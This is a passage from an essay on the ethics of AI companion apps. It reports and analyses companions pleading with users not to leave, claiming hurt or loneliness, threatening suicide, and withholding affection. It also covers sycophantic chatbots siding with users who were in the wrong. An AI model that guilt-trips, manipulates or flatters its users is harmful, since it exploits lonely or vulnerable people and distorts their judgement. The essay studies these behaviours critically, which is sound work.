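Teenagers use companions a lot, but the trials recruited adults and university students. In the Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, a third had chosen to discuss something important with an AI instead of a person, and 31% found AI conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. De Freitas considers adolescents especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control. A companion's disapproval could plausibly affect them more for this reason, but nobody has measured it. In Fang and colleagues' trial of adults, older participants were slightly more likely to become dependent, so vulnerability doesn't necessarily fall with age.

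Bereavement can take away both a source of comfort and someone to look after. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may want to care for an AI companion instead. A widower might be glad to be asked how he slept and to feel needed again, but his wish to care for somebody would make it harder for him to ignore a companion that claimed to be lonely. The Guangzhou survey is consistent with the idea that isolated older people gain most from companionship, but it didn't cover whether their companions made demands.

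Companion apps may help people in crisis more than other users, but may also harm them more. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it couldn't include people who had stopped using the app because it made them feel worse. Still, these accounts are a serious reason not to take companions away from distressed users without offering something better. Audits have also found that companion apps often respond badly to messages about depression or self-harm, and a person in that state can't be expected to comfort the software as well.

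### Adults who choose a companion

Restrictions meant to protect these groups could also affect adults who know what a companion is and want one anyway. Adults are free to live alone, keep difficult friends and spend their evenings on hobbies that don't improve their health. Many companion users seem content. In the Stanford study, people who used chatbots intensely and felt proud of it, or found it meaningful, had good wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues' figures suggest that replacing warm chatbots with cold ones would spare about one person in 23 from wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. The other 22 would get a chatbot that most people find less appealing, without that benefit.

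One objection is that the products partly create the desire for them. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people's interest in having an AI companion in future was about six points higher out of 100. But people acquire most of their tastes through exposure, including good ones, and nobody thinks piano lessons undermine a pupil's freedom to enjoy the piano. The objection is stronger when someone wants a companion more and more while enjoying it less, because their own experience gives them a reason to cut down.

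Removing the pressure to stay is easier to justify than removing the companion. De Freitas proposes that companies keep the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and empathy, and drop guilt appeals and displays of distress when users leave. A lonely adult could then keep the relationship and still go to bed when they wanted. The change would disappoint users who enjoy a needy or jealous character, though an app could let them ask for one explicitly.

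Fang and colleagues suggest a more intrusive measure: as someone uses a chatbot more, it becomes more emotionally distant and encourages them to see other people. The distance could hurt the people it is supposed to protect, though the encouragement seems harmless. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of participants who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. A dependent user who doesn't know why their companion has suddenly become distant may feel punished for needing it.

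## When enforcing a norm is manipulation

A friend who says "I was hurt that you didn't ring" is enforcing a norm, but few people would call that manipulation. The listener learns that not ringing hurt the friend, which is a reason to ring next time. So expressing disapproval isn't enough to make a companion AI's reproach manipulative. Something must also be wrong with how the reproach influences the user, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

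The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) separates the question of which kinds of influence count as manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The survey lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging and threatening to sulk. A good definition should cover most of these but not ordinary persuasion.

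Three messages from a companion make the competing definitions easier to compare:

- **The plea.** A user says goodnight, and the companion replies, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." De Freitas and his colleagues give this line as an example of emotional manipulation.
- **The request.** A user swears at the companion, and it replies, "Please don't insult me."
- **The advice.** It is two in the morning, the user has an early shift, and the companion says, "You should sleep. We can talk tomorrow."

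### Bypassing reason

Guilt trips and nagging can be manipulative even though the person thinks about how to respond. So the common idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning is too narrow if it means changing what people do without their thinking about it at all, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Read that way, it would also exclude all three messages, since the user reads each one and decides how to respond.

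Under a looser test, a message is manipulative if it works through something other than reasons, such as emotion. The plea is then manipulation, because it works through sympathy. The request might be too, if the user stops swearing out of automatic politeness. Only the advice is clearly not manipulation, because an early shift is a good reason to go to bed. But this test would also count a graphic warning about smoking, or a smart suit at a job interview, as manipulation.

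The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a subtler version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and do so by exploiting people's ability to reason. A user might think, "My friend will be alone if I go, and I shouldn't leave a friend alone." The reasoning is fine, but if nobody will be alone, it leads to the wrong conclusion, and whoever wrote the plea has used the user's decency to keep them from leaving.

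### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, influence is manipulative when the influencer tries to move a lever away from what the influencer thinks is its ideal setting.

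In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. She already knows what he wants, so he is sulking to make his preference count for more than they agreed it should, not to change her beliefs. A companion's plea could work the same way, by making its wish for company seem more important than the user's sleep.

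The standard is what the influencer believes, which makes manipulation similar to lying. Someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat isn't lying. Likewise, Noggle argues, a child who sulks because he truly thinks his wishes matter most isn't manipulating anyone, though he may be selfish. With a companion, the obvious beliefs to consider are the developer's. If the developer wrote the plea while believing that nobody suffers when a user logs off, the plea is manipulation, because it is meant to cause guilt that the developer thinks is misplaced. A developer who sincerely believed that the companion suffered would not be manipulating the user by this standard, even if the belief were false.

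Whether the request is manipulative depends on its wording. Adding "that really hurts me" is manipulative if the developer thinks that nothing can hurt the companion. "Let's keep this civil" isn't manipulative, because it makes no claim about feelings. The advice isn't manipulative either, as long as the developer thinks it is good advice.

### Pressure

Guilt trips may involve trickery, but nagging and emotional blackmail often work without it, by making it unpleasant to refuse. In an early account of manipulation as pressure, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a patient who takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, so the doctor hasn't coerced him, but refusing would be awkward. On their account, pressure is manipulative if it makes refusing worse for the person but falls short of coercion.

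The plea does this by making the user feel guilty for leaving. The request does it too, since it would now feel ruder to keep swearing. Any sanction that works makes it less comfortable to break a norm. A simple pressure test would therefore classify nearly all norm enforcement as manipulation, including a frown at someone who drops litter.

Two refinements, both covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoid this. Joel Rudinow counted pressure as manipulation only if it targets a weakness that supposedly makes the person unable to resist. On Noggle's more recent view, manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, when people give in against their better judgement. A user who thinks "I really should go to bed" but stays to stop the companion's pleading fits both descriptions if loneliness makes the plea hard to resist. Someone who stops swearing when asked usually agrees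 that they should, so they aren't acting against their better judgement.

The advice puts little pressure on anyone the first time, but it becomes nagging if the companion repeats it every five minutes. Alberts and colleagues point out that even well-meant reminders, such as those about healthy eating, can shame people or undermine their sense of autonomy.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition explains why people who discover they were manipulated often feel that the decision wasn't really theirs.

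Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden for a message to count as manipulation. It could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way somebody produced the message. A user can see that the companion is asking them to stay, but not whether the company kept that wording because it works well on lonely people late at night. If hiding that is enough, the plea may be manipulation even though the user can see it.

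Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice plans a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, yet this looks like manipulation. The case is also a problem for Noggle's test, because Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty.

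Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the target noticed. Whether Mike had manipulated Janice would then depend on how alert she was. The natural remedy would be to teach people to spot it, which puts the burden on the victims. A companion app could also avoid counting as manipulative by labelling its plea "This message is designed to keep you here", though some users would feel just as guilty about leaving.

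Defenders of the hidden-influence test reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like anything else. In their view, a guilt trip that the person can't resist is coercion, and someone who can resist but gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. Noticing an influence does give people some control over it. But coercion is too strong a word for an app that anyone can close, and calling guilt a bad reason leaves out who caused the guilt and why.

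### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own test is about how the influencer chooses a method. A person, *M*, tries to manipulate someone, *S*, if two things are true:

1. *M* aims to get *S* to do, think or feel something by using some method.
2. *M* disregards whether that method shows *S* any reasons *S* may have for doing so.

The manipulator would have used the method even if it showed the target no reasons. Klenk doesn't define manipulation as wrong, and suspects that it is often permissible for parents to manipulate young children.

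The plea is manipulation by this test if the company uses it because it keeps people chatting, and would have used a joke or a selfie if those had worked better. Now suppose a subscription company has its companions recommend sleep only because well-rested users cancel less often, and would switch to pleading if the figures changed. The advice is true and good for the user, but it is still manipulation by Klenk's test. It isn't manipulation by Noggle's test, because the company isn't trying to lead anyone astray.

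Noggle's verdict on that message seems better, since the user gets a good reason to sleep and acts on it. Importantly, though, Klenk's test shows that the company gives its users honest advice only as long as doing so is profitable.

### Where the tests disagree

None of these philosophers discussed all three messages, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their tests.

| Test | The plea | The request | The advice |
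|---|---|---|---|
| Works through something other than reasons | Manipulation | Possibly, if it works through habit | Not manipulation |
| Trickery | Manipulation if the developer thinks guilt is misplaced | Only if it claims a hurt the developer doesn't believe in | Not manipulation if the developer believes it |
| Pressure short of coercion | Manipulation | Mild manipulation, unless the test requires a weakness | Not manipulation unless it becomes nagging |
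| Hidden exploitation of weakness | Only if hiding the company's aim or targeting is enough | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulation if chosen only because it works | Manipulation if chosen only because it works | Manipulation if chosen only because it works |

The tests come closest to agreeing on the plea, with the strict version of the hidden-influence test as the main exception. They disagree about the request because a simple pressure test doesn't distinguish fair from unfair disapproval. They disagree about the advice because only Klenk's test can classify a helpful, truthful message as manipulative.

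Most of the verdicts are conditional, and the wording of a message rarely shows whether the condition is met. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. He doubts that software could reliably detect manipulation from text alone, so an auditor would also need to know why a companion produces such messages.

One way to deal with the disagreement is to combine the tests and count an influence as manipulation if it involves trickery, improper pressure or an exploited weakness. This covers more of the familiar cases than any single test. Klenk objects that a combined definition lumps together problems that need different solutions. For example, a notice explaining why the companion is asking the user to stay might help with hidden influence but would do little about pressure. The objection does little to show that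 there is only one kind of manipulation, but it is a good reason to say which kind a companion is using.

### When manipulation is wrong

Most philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong but sometimes justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may be doing the right thing, though it would be better to help her honestly. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. On his view, a companion AI that flatters a shy user into relaxing may be manipulating them harmlessly.

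When manipulation is wrong, it may be because it harms people, interferes with their control over their own lives, or treats them as machines to operate. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it violates some other right. Patricia Greenspan suggests that it is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Her explanation bears most directly on companion AI.

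Noggle describes one of those terms. He thinks genuine friendship depends on an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other, much as language depends on people mostly telling the truth. Strangers have made no such agreement, so people stay on their guard with a salesman. A company that offers its product as a friend invites users to drop their guard. If the companion then uses guilt to keep them from leaving, the company has broken the terms it offered.

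### A hurt that may not exist

A friend's complaint is useful evidence because friends don't usually claim to be hurt when they aren't. Suppose that a user thinks there is a 30% chance that they upset a friend. The friend would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it weren't (all the numbers here are invented). If the friend says so, the chance that the hurt is real becomes

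(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 87%.

Now suppose a companion is built to say it is hurt at 90% of goodbyes, whether or not it feels anything. The plea is equally likely either way, so it is not evidence of suffering. A user who thought there was a 1% chance that the companion could suffer should still think so afterward. The plea can make the user feel much guiltier without giving them any new reason to feel guilty.

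If a companion's training or instructions would make it say that it suffers whether or not it does, its words are poor evidence either way. A developer who is unsure whether AIs have feelings would therefore still mislead users by having the companion state its suffering as a fact. If companions did suffer whenever someone went to bed, users would have a real reason to stay, but the company would have a much stronger reason to stop building them that way.

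Leibo and colleagues avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious. They argue that communities decide, often for practical reasons, which rights and responsibilities to give an entity. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming it was conscious. By the same reasoning, a community could decide that people shouldn't abuse companions, perhaps because it doesn't want them to practise cruelty. A companion that said "Please don't insult me" would then be enforcing a real norm, even if it didn't feel insulted. Appealing to that norm would be more honest than pretending to be hurt.

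### A rule that serves someone else

Suppose a friend begs someone to stay another hour at a party, and it later turns out that the bar was paying the friend for every guest who stayed. The request would look different, even if the friend also enjoyed having them there. A companion AI's plea to stay similarly hides the company's interest.

The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for fair persuasion that rule out appealing to reasons the persuader doesn't accept or to emotions the persuader doesn't share. A company that doesn't believe its companion is lonely breaks both conditions when it has the companion plead loneliness. A company that truthfully said "We make more money if you stay" would satisfy them, though few users would stay for that reason.

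A rule isn't necessarily suspect because the company profits from it. A ban on abusing the companion may help the company keep its product pleasant and also help users who would otherwise get into the habit of being abusive. The problem is with rules whose only justification is the companion's supposed feelings, such as "Don't leave me tonight." A rule like "Get some sleep" is different because it is good advice regardless of who profits.

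### No way to answer back

Friends who rely too much on guilt risk losing the friendship, which limits how much they can demand. A user can be cold to a companion too, but the company loses nothing, and the companion may respond with more pleading. The user can only really punish the company by cancelling, leaving a bad review or complaining to a regulator. Cancelling hurts a devoted user far more than it hurts the company, which loses one subscription.

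This one-sidedness removes a check on guilt trips, so a company has less reason to ask whether its companion's demands are reasonable. But it doesn't make a message manipulative by itself. Doctors and parents also have more power than the people they advise, and much of their advice is fair.

Leibo and colleagues discuss a similar problem in maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can treat the ship as the defendant and sell it to pay for the damage. They suggest that a similar approach could work for AI systems with no identifiable owner. Most companions have an owner that anyone can look up, so blaming the companion would let the company avoid responsibility.

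### Users who know, consent or enjoy it

Some charges of manipulation fail if users know they are talking to software. A user who is certain that the companion feels nothing has no false belief about its feelings, and if they stay because they enjoy the conversation, nobody has tricked them. But some users who know it is software still feel guilty, as the Replika posts showed. A user in *My Boyfriend is AI* wrote that a companion was "'just' code" but that the connection felt very real, and that they didn't want to "force" it into a relationship. This user was already worried about the companion's consent, so a reproach about being pushy would probably have had some effect.

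Knowing that a companion is software may also do little to protect someone who has nowhere else to go. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who had been losing friends and had nobody to talk to. They wrote that they were attached to a fictional character and "aware it's not real", but it was the one place where they could consistently vent. A plea from the character could still pressure this user through the fear of losing that outlet.

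A better objection is that users have agreed to take part in a story. Playing on people's emotions in a theatre and bluffing in poker aren't wrong, because everyone has accepted the rules. Someone who chooses a jealous vampire as a boyfriend has little reason to complain about his jealousy. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was drawn to the app Nastia AI because it could make more explicit pictures. A rule against everything that upset other users would spoil what this participant had chosen.

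But a user who agrees to a story hasn't agreed to everything the character might do. An actor can beg another character not to go, but the play doesn't excuse begging an audience member not to leave the theatre. Someone who says goodnight to a companion may be leaving the story in the same way, and a plea at that moment works against their leaving. It would be different if the user had written the goodnight as a line in the story, or had asked for a character who makes goodbyes difficult. An app can't always distinguish these cases, but it could ask the user.

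Enjoyment is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. People can be glad that someone manipulated them, as the woman who stayed away from her abusive partner might be, and still wish that person had been honest. A user may also enjoy a companion's affection but dislike its guilt trips, as people do with relatives. But if a user understands the pressure, can turn it off and still wants it, the company does not seem to have wronged anyone.

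### Messages that nobody intended

Noggle's test requires an intention to lead someone astray, and a language model may have no intentions. If it has none, the companion can't manipulate anyone by that test. The company may not have manipulated anyone either, if it never planned the plea and the model learned it from romantic fiction.

Some philosophers think that manipulation needs less intention than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne argues that Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously mean to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to try to get one's way while being reckless about how. Both accounts suggest that a company can manipulate people without planning any particular guilt trip, but they don't show that a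 program can manipulate, because they are about people, who have motives even when they don't notice them.

Klenk's example of web software is a closer parallel to a company that selects a companion's replies by whether users keep typing. The software tests several designs on visitors and automatically adopts the one that sells most, which might be deceptive. The site's owner doesn't intend to trick anybody but is indifferent to how the design works, and by Klenk's test that indifference is enough for manipulation. Klenk also suggests that a system can function manipulatively without any intention, if the function of its messages is to produce behaviour and not to show people reasons.

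*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for an intention when the system has none of its own, including the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's intentions and the effects that someone could have foreseen. Foreseeable effects matter most for companions that plead without being instructed to. A company may not expect the first plea its model produces. But experiments have now shown that such replies can prolong conversations, so a company that leaves them in place can't easily call the effect an accident.

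One could also reserve the word "manipulation" for beings with intentions and say that companions do something similar. The choice of word makes little difference, because a user who loses an hour of sleep to a companion's plea is harmed equally either way, and the company can still remove the plea.

### Guilt between people

Human partners also use guilt, and it would be odd to hold software to a higher standard. Sarah Buss argues that romantic love often involves manipulation and may require it. If people accept some exaggeration and deliberate sulking from a human partner, perhaps they should accept them from an artificial one.

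The comparison with human partners supports less than it seems to, because guilt-tripping can be both common and wrong. Noggle observes that a large share of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation. When guilt between partners is fair, it is usually because one has let the other down. "You said you'd be home for dinner" can be a fair reproach from a partner who cooked and waited. An AI companion that says the same thing hasn't cooked, and its software may not have been running while the user was out.

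Human partners also hurt and forgive each other in turn, so each has some reason to be fair. A companion can imitate this by apologising when the user objects, but that doesn't give the company any reason to be fair.

Some of what companions do is acceptable under this comparison. If a user promises to practise the piano and asks the companion to hold them to it, "You said you'd practise today" is a fair reproach, even from software. It refers to a real promise, the user benefits from keeping it, and the companion doesn't have to pretend that anyone is disappointed.

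## Whether a companion should ever correct its user

A reminder about piano practice is easy to defend because the user asked for it, but users don't ask for most corrections. If a man tells his companion that he mocked his sister at a party and that she deserved it, the companion can agree, stay neutral or object. The best argument for objecting comes from research on the effects of chatbots agreeing with users.

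### Flattery after a quarrel

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 leading models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models on average sided with the writer in 51% of them.

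The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because it is the average of the gaps in three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). On that reading, the models endorsed about 87% of actions in the everyday advice questions, where humans endorsed 39%.

Three experiments tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read an AI's verdict. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got a flattering reply with those who got a disapproving one.

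| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chats, willingness to repair changed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In their letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had met disapproval. This may be partly because flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

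People trusted an adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but its verdict influenced them just as much. They also preferred flattery, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering model again. A company that follows its users' ratings therefore has little reason to build a companion that objects to what they say.

These experiments had no neutral group, so they tested disapproval as much as flattery. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the instructions for the live chats. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to do the opposite. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, whatever the user had done, so the disapproving one presumably left some people who had behaved well more willing to apologise. The results show that a chatbot can change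 how people judge their own behaviour, but the change can make that judgement less accurate.

A companion can't easily avoid this influence by staying neutral, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments covered single conversations, mostly with an AI the person had no relationship with, and measured intentions rather than later behaviour. But one participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, who was in a relationship with an AI, also found it hard to tell whether a companion was giving the right answer or the one they wanted to hear.

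### Habits learned from compliant machines

A companion that never objects might also change what users expect from other people. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen et al., 2026) suggests that habits people practise with machines carry over to their dealings with each other, an effect it calls "norm leakage". Someone who gives a chatbot curt orders and always gets a pleasant answer may become impatient with a friend who expects a "please".

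The paper is a perspective article with no new experiments. Its clearest evidence is a set of studies by Tey and colleagues, in which a total of 1,261 people worked with the same GPT-4 model, labelled either as an AI or as a human called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI wrote more demanding messages and later judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The effect was small (*d* = 0.24). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the AI group would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time.

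Both groups used the same model, so its compliance can't explain the difference. The article also describes an economic game with 4,171 participants, in which people who had met uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans. In another study, people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish human wrongdoers. These studies suggest that behaviour can spread from machines to people. But an unfair machine is nearly the opposite of a flattering companion, so the studies don't show that obedient companions teach users to expect obedience.

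Gu and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They say that nearly all the evidence is short-term, that some users may practise patience with AI, and that more assertive systems could help, harm or have unintended effects. They still recommend that AI systems answer demeaning messages calmly and firmly, explain when a request is unacceptable, and stay respectful without flattery.

Knox and colleagues similarly suggest that avoiding "always warm, never critical" characters might preserve people's tolerance for the friction in healthy relationships. They also advise against displays of fear or suffering that make users protective, unless these serve a clear and beneficial purpose. These recommendations are compatible because a companion can criticise its user without claiming to be hurt.

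### Four ways for a machine to disapprove

People already sanction machines, for example by giving a reply a thumbs-down. Leibo and colleagues use the term "bidirectional sanctioning" for an arrangement in which machines sanction people as well. They describe four mild forms:

- explaining what appropriate behaviour would be
- chiding the user, for example when they ask how to bully a friend
- refusing a request, which can feel like a reproach even without a lecture
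- upvoting or downvoting the user

Chatbots already do the first three. Rating users sounds the most sinister, but the researchers say the rating needn't be public or even stored. The system could send it only to the user, who could ignore it. Grok's romance meter is less innocent because its score affects how warmly Ani treats the user. Unlike an explanation, a low score conveys only disapproval and gives the user nothing to argue with.

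The researchers also say that companions should be willing to impose light sanctions on their users. They retell a journalist's account of a man who exchanged racist memes with a friend as a joke. Within six months he had come to believe them, and he allegedly went on to commit violence. The researchers point out that the friend could have been a chatbot. They expect companions that mirror their users to be common, because businesses have an obvious reason to treat the customer as always right.

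Their own review of social media research suggests caution. Showing people more opposing views had no effect in some studies and made people more extreme in others, perhaps because they argued back. A companion that lectures someone about a meme could therefore strengthen his belief in it. The sycophancy experiments are more encouraging, but they involved quarrels with people the participants often had reasons to care about.

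### Who chooses the norms

Leibo and colleagues worry most about who would control the sanctions. A government could order every chatbot to scold impolite speech, which they find "relatively dystopian" for the liberal democracies they live in. They also give the opposing view of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks elected governments may legitimately try to change norms, as they have with smoking and condom use, but only if nobody loses by it. Compulsory politeness would probably fail that test, since people who like to speak bluntly would lose something. The researchers conclude that bidirectional sanctioning needs, at minimum, a robust governance structure to decide what gets sanctioned.

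The company usually decides whether a companion corrects its user. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating the relationship as one between user and AI, with the provider as a mere "layer" or "enabler". A human friend's odd views on manners affect only a few people. Suppose a character has ten million weekly users and chides 2% of them for swearing (both figures are invented). One line in a system prompt would then produce 200,000 reproaches a week, and none of these users could see that the others got the same message.

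Social norms are normally hard to control in this way because many people have to change together. A popular companion could weaken that protection by changing what many people hear at once. Schools, churches and newspapers also reach millions, but largely in public, where others can answer them. A companion speaks in private to someone who may trust it as a friend.

No single set of manners would suit all these users. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which software rated drag queens' posts as toxic because it didn't recognise playful insults, and other work showing that moderation flags posts in African American English too often. A companion that made the same mistakes would scold people for speaking normally in their own community. Even the sycophancy research reflects local norms, because it used Reddit readers' verdicts and American participants. Cheng and colleagues warn that the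 results may not apply in cultures with very different norms.

Leibo and colleagues would let communities and app developers set their own standards, learn from users' feedback and disclose any norms that a central authority has chosen. They admit that an extremist group could then build a chatbot to suit itself. Their proposal also works best if people can easily leave an app whose standards they dislike, which is hard for someone who would lose two years of shared history with a companion. Disclosure is easier to apply to companions, since a company could publish what its characters object to and let outsiders criticise the list.

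### Ending an abusive conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models a stronger sanction than a reproach: the ability to end a chat when a user is persistently harmful or abusive. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) gives the possible welfare of the models as the main reason. The company said it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status, but that in tests Claude had shown "apparent distress" with users seeking harmful content. Letting the models end chats was a precaution with little downside in case their welfare mattered.

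Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to end a chat if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't send more messages in the closed chat, but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic included the editing option because people might otherwise lose long conversations that mattered to them.

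Unlike the woman whose BIMOBIMO boyfriend blocked her, a Claude user doesn't have to apologise or pay to continue, and Anthropic gains no obvious extra engagement from closing a chat. In the announcement, Anthropic is also open about its uncertainty and doesn't tell users that they have hurt anyone.

The feature is meant to let the model end a chat, not to improve the user's manners, so it offers limited guidance on whether a companion should correct its user. Someone with a Claude companion could still experience a closed chat as a rejection. The company alone decides what counts as abuse, although users can send feedback.

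### Wording and proportion

Robotics researchers have tested how a machine should phrase a rebuke. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) had 31 people make improper requests to a robot, which answered in one of four styles. The requests ranged from handing over a colleague's payment code to playing a harmless prank on him. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people who watched videos online. The table gives their average ratings out of 7.

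| The robot's reply | Effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| An apology, then "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| "Hey friend", then a joking hint about getting into trouble | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 |

People preferred a robot teammate at work to use direct language rather than familiarity or hints. This could be a problem for companions, which usually speak in a familiar style. But "Hey friend" may sound less false from a companion the user has talked to for two years than from a workplace robot.

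The researchers recommend "bounded proportionality", which means making a rebuke firmer for a worse offence but always keeping it direct. Their ratings support directness more than proportionality. The formal apology did well for both minor and serious offences, and matching the reply to the offence did not clearly make it more effective. The researchers suggest their four offences may have covered too narrow a range, and cite other studies in which proportion mattered.

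Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, offer a formula for the value of a rebuke, which they themselves call naive. For a private chat, where the user is the only person present, it simplifies to

*U* = |*S*<sub>actual</sub> − *S*<sub>user</sub>| − |*S*<sub>actual</sub> − *S*<sub>rebuke</sub>| − *I* × *F*.

*S*<sub>actual</sub> is how serious the offence is, *S*<sub>user</sub> is how serious the user thinks it is, and *S*<sub>rebuke</sub> is how serious the rebuke implies it is. *F* is how much the rebuke threatens the user's self-image, and *I* is how much that image matters to them in this conversation.

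Suppose a user sends his sister a cruel message that deserves a seriousness rating of 6 out of 10, but he would give it a 2 (all these numbers are invented). The value of a rebuke is his original error, minus the error in the rebuke, minus the embarrassment it causes him. If an accurate rebuke causes 1 point of embarrassment, its value is 4 − 0 − 1 = 3. A furious rebuke that implies a 10 is also off by 4 points, and if it causes 3 points of embarrassment, its value is 4 − 4 − 3 = −3. Now suppose he depends on the companion and cares four times as much about its opinion. The accurate rebuke then causes 4 points of embarrassment, so its value is 0. Gentler wording could reduce the embarrassment without making the offence sound less serious.

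The formula assumes that somebody knows the true seriousness. If the siblings have always traded insults and the message deserves only a 2, the user was right, and the "accurate" rebuke is worth 0 − 4 − 1 = −5. Wen and Williams leave open whose norms a robot should use and suggest asking the communities concerned. They also note that embarrassment can be useful. In Confucian ethics, for example, a rebuke can help someone develop a "heart of shame" as part of becoming a better person. But they warn that a robot that valued shame too highly might look for chances to humiliate people.

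Whether a machine should rebuke anyone is a separate question from how it should word the rebuke. Participants in Mott and colleagues' online study asked who could see the robot's records, whether it reported misconduct, and whose values it had. The researchers conclude that such concerns should take priority over perfecting the wording. They are particularly worried about companion robots for adolescents, who may discuss their mental health or sexuality without realising that the robot could be used to monitor them.

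### Conditions for acceptable correction

Taken together, this research suggests four conditions for a fair correction, although none of these researchers proposes this exact list.

When a companion corrects its user, it should give a reason the user can examine. A man who is told "Your sister may think you're ashamed of her" can check that against what he knows about her, but he has no similar way to check "I'm disappointed in you", and the disappointment may not exist. A reason can also persuade a user who doubts that software is entitled to scold him, because he can judge the reason on its merits.

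The correction should also serve an interest other than keeping the user on the app. It might protect the sister, the user's own plans, or people a racist joke would hurt. The company may also benefit, but the correction should be worth making even if it didn't.

A proportionate companion limits how often it objects as well as how harshly. Commenting on every swear word is nagging, even if each comment is polite. One remark about a cruel message is enough, but the companion should refuse a request for help with bullying.

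Finally, the user should be free to disagree or leave without penalty. The companion shouldn't turn cold, deduct affection points or keep bringing the matter up. Refusing to help with something harmful isn't a penalty in this sense, because the user loses only the help. Ending an abusive chat is closer to one, but Anthropic's version keeps the loss small by letting the user start a new chat immediately.

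The character in Chen and Hiniker's study who objected to a woman's party dress, and threatened suicide when she wanted to leave, clearly fails these conditions. A companion that meets them can't forbid a dress, but it can discuss clothes, for example by mentioning that the party is outdoors and snow is forecast.

### A hard case

Suppose a lonely man talks to his companion every night. He says he is going to skip his mother's sixtieth birthday party because she always criticises him, and he asks the companion, which has heard only his side, to agree that he is right. Missing the party would be a serious breach of duty in some families, while in others staying away from a hurtful parent would be sensible, even brave.

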